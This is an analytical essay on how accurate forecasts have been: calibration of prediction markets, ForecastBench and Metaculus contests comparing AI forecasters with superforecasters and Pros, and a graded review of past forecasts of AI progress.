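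Small or correlated question sets also reward gambling. Metaculus divides its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, and calls this essentially proper only when there are enough independent questions. A guaranteed total of 10 gives a square of 100, but an even chance of 0 or 20 gives an average square of 200. The forum post *challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* makes a similar point about counting top-ten finishes. Its author had done well on a set of a dozen questions partly by saying about 20% where the crowd said 40%, and none of those events happened. If ten independent events each have a true chance of 20%, there is an 11% chance that none of them happens, so even a correct forecaster needs luck to get a result that good. On another set, one bad miss accounted for most of the difference between forecasters.

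### What one missed 5% forecast shows

If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 5% and another gave it 40%, the first gets a Brier score of 0.90 and the second gets 0.36. If the first forecaster usually does better by 0.02 per question, they need 27 more questions to make up the difference.

If an event given a 5% chance happens, that miss is only weak evidence that the forecaster is bad, because such events should happen one time in twenty. The miss would be four times as likely from a forecaster whose "5%" events really happen 20% of the time. If that is the alternative, someone who was 90% confident in the forecaster's calibration should still be 69% confident after the miss. Over twenty independent 5% forecasts, a calibrated forecaster has a 64% chance of at least one miss, an 8% chance of three or more, and a 1.6% chance of four or more. Four misses would therefore be a serious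 problem, unless the same surprise caused them all.

A miss is stronger evidence against a model if someone else had published a much higher probability for the outcome beforehand. Kokotajlo's version of the August 2026 timelines model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one calculated from METR's November estimate. If a rival model had given it 40%, the likelihood ratio would be at least ten in the rival's favour. Without such a rival, the miss is a good reason to look for a mistake in the model, but it doesn't prove there is one.

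### A million settled questions

With enough questions, researchers can check calibration much more precisely. In October 2026 the journal PNAS published a study by a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. The forecasts span ten years and twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years.

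Overall, events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) adds that the forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate as the event approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. In Murphy's terms, reliability was good from early on, and resolution improved.

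The exceptions matter more for AI. The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections. A 60% price on a technology event is therefore probably somewhat too high.

The average over technology questions may not hold for forecasts of AI progress. The AI Digest medians for revenue and OSWorld, for example, were both too low. Both findings can be true because many technology contracts depend on whether a particular thing happens by a deadline. They resolve No if a company is a week late, even if the underlying technology is improving faster than anyone expected.

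The study's preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious, describing the forecasts as informative in aggregate and mentioning over- and underestimation in "highly consequential areas". This caution is justified, because overestimates in some areas can cancel out underestimates in others, making the forecasts look well calibrated across a million questions.

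In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) measured calibration errors by fitting a version of Platt scaling to 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, separately for each subject area and time before resolution. Political prices were too close to 50%, so a contract price of 70 cents one week before resolution meant a probability of about 83%. Weather prices in the last two days were too extreme. About half of the variation between subject areas was noise, once Le accounted for several contracts depending on the same event.

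Le's study has no separate category for technology, so it gives no correction for the prices of AI contracts. It puts 42.5% of Polymarket's contracts, including those on technology launches, under "Other". Until someone scores a large set of AI questions separately, forecasters who use these prices can keep their own record, with different groups for product launches, benchmark scores and regulation.

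## Comparing AI forecasters with the best humans

ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval both compare AI systems with top human forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In 2026, the best AI systems and the best humans scored too close to tell apart in both contests. The two contests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

### ForecastBench

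Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from economic statistics, share prices, conflict records and Wikipedia. The other half are "market questions" from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND's forecasting platform, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

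In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Its tests of the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

None of these p-values is near the usual threshold of 0.05, but a high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal. If the errors follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.41 puts Cassi about 0.2 standard errors behind the superforecasters, and 0.14 puts Google DeepMind about 1.1 behind. Cassi's result looks like a tie, but Google DeepMind's could easily reflect a real gap.

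By September, superforecasters had an overall score of 68.9 on the Brier Index, and the best AI had 68.8. The index runs from 0 to 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. Harford reports a score of 62.8 for an ordinary human forecast and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. He adds that everyone on the list is closer to guessing than to perfection.

AI systems caught up with superforecasters on dataset questions first, in May. This makes sense, because forecasters can do well on them by looking up a lot of data and calculating base rates. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only dataset questions. Those rankings can change quickly. Good Judgment noticed that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but only one still did in mid-April.

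On market questions, Cassi passed the superforecasters at the end of June, and by August it led 76.6 to 75.6. The institute considers this result more significant because market questions often need judgment about one-off events. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that some of them are really about data, such as the Messi question and one on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

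### The 2024 baseline

According to Dominus, the superforecasters' score comes from forecasts that 39 of them made on a single day, July 21, 2024, and 57 of their market questions have since resolved. The AI entries have answered up to 3,076 market questions, none of which are among those 57. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty to make the scores comparable, but the institute warns that the adjustment gets less reliable over time.

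Even if the adjustment is perfect, the superforecasters' score is uncertain because it rests on only 57 questions. Dominus's 95% confidence interval for their advantage over the market corresponds to index scores from about 72.6 to 79.6, and Cassi's 76.6 is well inside that range. Testing the AI systems on thousands more questions won't narrow the range, because the uncertainty is in the human score.

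Good Judgment also objects to the conditions. The superforecasters had many questions and little time, and mostly worked alone. About eight people answered each question, while even a basic Good Judgment job uses at least 16, who can discuss the question and update their forecasts. AI developers also now know the format and sources of the dataset questions and can prepare for them.

These objections are fair if the question is whether an AI system can replace a team of superforecasters. The Good Judgment Project's research found that forecasters do better when they work in teams and update their forecasts, and the people ForecastBench tested did little of either. The objections matter less to someone choosing between an AI system and one skilled person who has only an afternoon.

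The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and Harford reported that it was gathering more human forecasts. No results seem to have been published as of early December. Good Judgment argues that forecasts from another one-off round would also go out of date, and it would prefer a continuous contest in which people can update their forecasts.

### Winning by entering often

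In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033. Some of the superforecasters who gave early dates didn't think beating the baseline would mean much. One of them, quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

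Suppose 20 AI systems are each one standard error worse than the superforecasters. If their luck is independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them ranks higher than the superforecasters by chance. The best of the 20 would typically appear ahead by about 0.9 standard errors.

Luck may well explain Cassi's one-point lead on market questions, but it is a poor explanation for Cassi being near the top of three different contests, because luck on one leaderboard doesn't carry over to another. Cassi also came sixth of 173 bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament and was fourth in the Metaculus Cup that August, ahead of nearly all the human entrants.

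### Can any of them beat the market?

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, so a system may get a high score just by copying the price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment says nobody has established whether the top systems also copy the prices.

Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed price every time would score about 70.9 on market questions. The institute's own plain models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, so copying the price unchanged would have scored higher. Cassi and the superforecasters both scored well above 70.9, which means they improved on the price. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

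Some of the top anonymous entries were within half a percentage point of the market on 40 to 67% of their forecasts. Copying may explain this, but about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where any sensible forecast would be close to the price.

Dominus tested each of 527 forecasters against the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that none clearly beat it and 442 did significantly worse. The test is stricter than Dominus's headline suggests because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due. The price ForecastBench displayed was ten days older and less accurate, so a forecaster could beat it and still fail the test.

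Without the correction, two entries beat the market: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Chance alone would produce about two such results. Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction because other people had singled out both entries weeks earlier. That argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark since 2024, but is much weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high score on largely the same questions.

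Some people say their bots make money from markets. A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. This is compatible with Dominus's result. A trader can pick the few prices that look wrong, while ForecastBench scores a system on everything. (People whose bots lost their $35 are also less likely to bring it up at a conference.)

The Financial Times compared an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI matched the market but didn't beat it, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters consistently beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut, but a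 92% forecast would have scored only 0.006 worse on the Brier score. With just eight scheduled decisions a year, it would take a long time to prove an advantage that small.

### Metaculus's professionals against the bots

FutureEval avoids ForecastBench's biggest problem, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus picks ten of its best forecasters, called Pros, and hides their forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the Pros answered 99 of those.

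Metaculus then made a team from each side and took the median of its members' forecasts on yes/no questions. It chose the ten bots by their results on the questions the Pros hadn't answered. This largely deals with the objection about luck, since a bot that got lucky on those questions wouldn't be expected to get lucky again on the other 99.

The head-to-head score for a yes/no question is 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability), using the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

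| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. A score of −1.25 means they gave it about 99% as much.

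Until 2026 there was no sign that the bots were catching up with the Pros. In July, Good Judgment still cited Metaculus's statement that the Pros had led every contest "by a large margin". The spring results, published in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), made that statement out of date.

The spring change is far too large to be noise. The two teams also disagreed less. The confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to about 18. Better bots would have this effect, but some of it may come from easier questions, on which everyone ends up near the same answer.

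The Pros did better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots did worse than the Pros on yes/no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but better on numerical ones (+3.47). This pattern may not last, because the set included only nine multiple-choice questions and 21 numerical ones.

The summer result (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*) is closer to a tie than the spring result but less precise. Its two-sided p-value of 0.935 implies the wide interval in the table, so either team could be about six points better. The spring analysis reported a one-sided p-value of 0.247, equivalent to 0.494 two-sided. The improvement from −1.25 in spring to −0.26 in summer could also easily be due to chance.

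Individual Pros still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. If the ten Pros and the ten best bots were equally good and their luck was independent, Pros would take all of the top four places only about 4% of the time. Their luck isn't fully independent, because people who think alike do well on the same questions, but the summer result is still some evidence that the best humans are better than any single bot.

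The ranking uses total scores, which penalizes bots that break down and miss questions. One of Preseen's bots came 15th in spring because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. It would have come fifth by average score.

The teams are nearly level partly because combining forecasts helped the bots a lot. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the team of ten bots scored −1.25. A single AI forecaster may therefore not be as accurate as the team.

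### The Metaculus Cups

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots compete on about 50 questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places.

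De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but compares the Cups to exhibition matches. With only 50 questions, luck matters a great deal. Early in the summer Cup, only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were back in the top ten, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

 

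A Cup ranking can make a bot look better than it is, because most entrants answer only a few questions. In spring 2026, the plain bot that Metaculus itself entered came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. Among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, it also came 33rd, which is below the middle. Metaculus's plain bots had also finished below the middle of that group in the previous two Cups.

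It's unclear whether AI forecasters will now pull ahead. Astral Codex Ten cites a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance and no forecaster can remove it. The near-ties in spring and summer 2026 fit this prediction. They would also occur if bots were steadily improving and had just caught up with people before overtaking them. Two seasons aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but another year of contests probably will be.

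### Why Metaculus doubted earlier claims of parity

Well before 2026, developers had claimed that their AI systems matched top forecasters, mostly based on backtests. In a review published in May 2026, Metaculus said it didn't accept these results as proof. In a backtest, a model can get access to the answer in several ways.

One is search. A search engine may date an article wrongly, so a filter for pages from before the question opened lets through one written afterwards. The AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. That sounds negligible, but a system reads many results for each forecast. If it reads 20 and leaks are spread evenly, it has a 28% chance of seeing at least one. (Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the true figure lower.)

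A very small number of leaked answers could also change the result. The AIA Forecaster's Brier score in its backtest was only 0.003 better than the superforecasters'. Leaks that gave away the answers to 3% of the questions would be enough to account for that difference.

The model's training data can also contain the answer. Developers state a training cutoff, the date when the data should end, but the data sometimes covers later events. Telling the model to ignore this information doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper cited by Metaculus, measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were asked to pretend they didn't have it.

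Some of the claimed leads were tiny even before allowing for leakage. In 2024 Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. If the difference had a standard deviation of 0.065 across questions, as it does between the superforecasters and the market, the standard error would be 0.005, nearly three times the lead. The system was ahead only after Platt scaling, which the researchers hadn't applied to the crowd's forecasts. Another researcher, Halawi, found that the result didn't replicate on different questions.

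The live contests suggest that this claim was premature, since Metaculus's best bots still lost to the Pros by 11.3 points in the same quarter. The AIA Forecaster's claim, published in 2025, has held up better, since a team of other developers' bots was nearly level with the Pros by the following spring. That result doesn't validate the backtest, but the backtest's conclusion was close to correct.

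### Conditional and causal questions

Most questions in these contests are about whether something will happen. People making decisions about AI more often want a conditional forecast, such as how likely a serious AI accident is if Congress passes a licensing law. Several companies already sell these forecasts, including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. This is evidence of failure, but the models tested are now a year old, and the institute is working on a new test. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether it was better or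 worse than a typical smart person.

Progress is hard to measure because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, researchers need 1,000 questions to score about 100 forecasts.

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question a decision maker has in mind. Suppose there is a 30% chance that next year's AI models will be dangerous, and that a licensing law would halve the risk of an accident:

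| Next year's models | Chance that the law passes | Accident risk without the law | Accident risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (30%) | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Not dangerous (70%) | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The correct conditional forecasts are a 7.5% chance of an accident if the law passes and 4.9% if it doesn't. The law halves the risk whether or not the models are dangerous, but it appears to make accidents more likely because Congress is more likely to pass it when the models are dangerous.

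The solution is to forecast separately for each set of circumstances and compare only within a set, as in each row of the table. Ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI system. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

Such a study is difficult because nobody can rerun history without the law. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure how often each outcome happens and what the change caused. They can then compare an AI system's ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts with the true figures.

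Forecasting a game with fixed rules is easier than forecasting the world, so scores won't transfer from one to the other. A reasonable starting assumption is that the drop in scores from ordinary to causal forecasts will be similar in both. For now, there is evidence that AI systems were bad at conditional forecasts, and almost no evidence either way about causal ones.

### Questions about AI itself

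AI forecasters that nearly match the best humans on elections and share prices may not do so on AI developments, and neither ForecastBench nor FutureEval tests this well. ForecastBench's dataset questions come from sources that have little to do with AI progress. FutureEval includes AI as one of 17 subject areas, but its spring analysis breaks down scores only by question type, not by subject.

A breakdown would have been too imprecise to be of much use anyway. If ten of the 99 shared questions had been about AI, the confidence interval for those ten would have extended at least 11 points either way, enough to include both a tie and a gap as large as the one in 2024. To match the precision of the whole spring contest, Pros would have to answer about 99 AI questions.

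Most of the questions that have resolved also had short deadlines. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved within about five months. Some ForecastBench questions run for up to ten years, but those scored so far are mainly the shortest. A good record on these questions is a reason to trust an AI forecaster's estimate of OpenAI's revenue next quarter, but a much weaker reason to trust its date for AGI.

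None of this shows that AI systems are worse than people at forecasting AI, because that comparison is missing. Even if the two tied, both could be wrong in the same direction. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress.

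## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated its pace. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies overestimated the pace, and only slightly.

Enough forecast dates have now passed to test that claim. The table covers FRI's 2022 tournament, the AI Digest survey for 2025, the *AI 2027* scenario, FRI's LEAP panel and a few others. "Too slow" means things moved faster than forecast.

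| When | Who | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | FRI tournament | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025: superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| 2022 | FRI tournament | The scores AI reached on three other tests: superforecasters 12% on average, experts 30% | Reached | Too slow |
| Dec 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a famous open maths problem: 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow |
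| Winter 2024–25 | AI Digest | FrontierMath, end of 2025: 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Same | AI Digest | RE-Bench: 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| Same | AI Digest | SWE-Bench Verified: 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Same | AI Digest | OSWorld: 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Same | AI Digest | Cybench: 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Same | AI Digest | Revenue of three AI companies: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Same | AI Digest | Americans who call technology the top national problem: 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |
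| Apr 2025 | *AI 2027* | SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025: 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Same | *AI 2027* | OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025: $18 billion | About $20 billion | Close |
| Same | *AI 2027* | $500 billion valuation: June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| Same | *AI 2027* | Top AI company's revenue, September 2026: $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Aug 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026: 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
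| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026: 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| 2025–26 | LEAP superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026: $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Spring 2026 | LEAP experts | 80% time horizon, end of 2026: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably too slow |
| Summer 2026 | Top forecasters | AI solves a Millennium problem in 2026: 5% | September 2026 | Too slow |

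Twelve of the 19 forecasts were too slow, four were too fast and three were close.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, FRI brought 169 people together for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

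| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts clearly did better here, but how much better depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, multiplying the probabilities in each column shows that the experts gave the full set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But better language models led to all four results. If the results were completely dependent, the full set would be exactly as likely as Olympiad gold alone, and the experts' advantage would shrink to a factor of 3.7.

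Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The superforecasters therefore did better than the experts on other topics, probably including climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic, but the superforecasters were less so because of the same scepticism about new technology that had made their AI forecasts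 less accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The AI misses stand out more because the tournament as a whole favoured people who expected little to happen.

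The forecasters with the best short-term records disagreed about long-term risk, and the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about existential risks were all close to zero. Neither the superforecasters' misses on AI benchmarks nor their good record elsewhere therefore shows whether their low estimates of extinction risk are right.

In an earlier contest, run by the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt in mid-2021, professional forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and forecasts in a follow-up contest for 2023 were again too low. AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. FRI found the reverse, so neither group has been consistently more accurate.

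### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The AI Digest respondents expected fast progress and were predicting only a year ahead. They did well on benchmarks, partly by luck. Their apparent best result was on FrontierMath, where the median forecast was 40% and the outcome was 40.7%. The median was this close because it combined forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model with later ones that overreacted to it. Epoch AI reports that the median before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high.

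Respondents' worst benchmark forecast was for Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where they predicted too low a score. Some argued that the tasks were hard but didn't extend the trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that would follow. Respondents predicted too high a score on SWE-Bench Verified, because companies were training their models to do well on it and scores often rise quickly in the middle of the range. Epoch AI's reviewer thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't end up nearer 90%.

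The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Three of these questions could be settled, and all three resolved Yes:

| Risk rating | Median forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | 0.49 |
| Average | | 0.26 |

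Answering 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the mistake on the last one is instructive. A model could meet OpenAI's criteria for "high" either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents correctly argued that the first was unlikely but paid too little attention to the second, which is what happened.

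Some of these forecasters gave ranges that were supposed to contain the answer 80% of the time. Across the seven numerical questions they gave 906 usable ranges, and about 77% contained the result, which is close to calibrated overall. The share varied widely by question, from 87% on SWE-Bench Verified to 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. Seven outcomes are too few to establish whether these forecasters were overconfident, and people who give a range may be more careful than those who don't.

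People who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the others did. Their forecasts for the AI research benchmarks were slightly less accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39), so a year of results gave little reason to favor either group's view.

### The first LEAP results

LEAP's early results look worse. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

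That sounds like five years of progress in a few weeks, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. Each is worth almost seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. Earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast was still too low, but the score exaggerates how much better AI had become in those weeks. (Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 higher still, at 53%.)

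Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 94% in September 2026, more than three years earlier than he forecast. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a useful test because its predictions were unusually specific and aggressive. In February 2026, its creators graded the predictions for 2025. For each measure, they divided the actual rate of progress by the predicted rate. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At that rate, the progress that the scenario predicts for 12 months would take about 18 months.

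Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% by giving each category of prediction equal weight. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and the median is 84%, although they consider both worse indicators. The time-horizon grade depends on which curve progress is compared with. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their model but only 66% of the pace in the faulty chart they had shared with the public.

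Progress on SWE-Bench Verified was especially slow. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Progress on using AI to speed up AI research was also behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace. They graded their own work, but they published the predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so others can check their grading.

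The grade rose as more data arrived. A note added in July raised it to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. By their calculation, METR's November estimate implied that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. This evidence comes from one company and has wide error bars. But if it's right, the scenario has gone from too fast to too slow in its forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research, the process that drives its plot.

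### Mathematics

Forecasters have made their biggest mistakes about mathematics. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, AI could solve 2% of its problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who helped write the benchmark's harder problems, describes a feeling that the benchmark would remain difficult for AI for years and that AI wouldn't get past 5%. Within months, AI was solving 10–25% of the problems.

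Forecasts about famous open problems were further off. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving or helping to solve one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

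Alexander reports that even in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September and the Riemann proof in November. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

A median of 2054 sounds much more foolish than a 5% forecast, but the two were about equally surprised. If the chance is the same every year, a median of 2054 seen from December 2024 means 2.3% a year, or about 4% by September 2026. The summer forecasters gave 5% to a period of about six months, which is nearly 10% a year. They had noticed that something was changing, and thought a solution about four times as likely in any given year as the researchers had. It still wasn't nearly enough. (Some of these forecasts may still score well under strict settlement rules.)

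Todd gives two reasons why his forecast was wrong. He didn't expect AI to max out FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The second view was common and hard to test beforehand.

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, correctly predicted this kind of progress in mathematics, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt makes a lot of predictions, so one correct one isn't strong evidence of skill, but it does show that the outcome was conceivable in advance.

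### Forecasts that were too fast

Todd's conclusion seems less obvious to anyone who remembers what AI company leaders promised. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and four of those were wrong:

- In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. The number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.
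- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025.

The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025.

A site that collects attention-grabbing predictions will include a lot of hype, so one in five isn't a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts are right. Some of the verdicts also depend on the grader. The ledger marks Altman's prediction as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo, looking at the same year, rated as fairly accurate a passage in *AI 2027* that included the claim that AIs would "function more like employees".

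Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. That fits Demis Hassabis's remark about the Millennium problems, although a rival company achieved the result first. The LEAP panel's forecasts were mostly far below those of such leaders, who have been closer on benchmarks and mathematics.

On wider effects, forecasts have often been too fast:

- LEAP's experts expected self-driving cars to spread much faster than they have so far.
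- AI Digest's respondents expected public concern about technology to quadruple or more, and it rose only slightly.
- *AI 2027* had China bringing its AI companies under central control by mid-2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo found the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots, models that write out their reasoning, and the rise of AI agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but neither happened to the extent he feared. Forecasters can often extrapolate AI capabilities from past trends, but they have no similar trends for predicting how a government will react.

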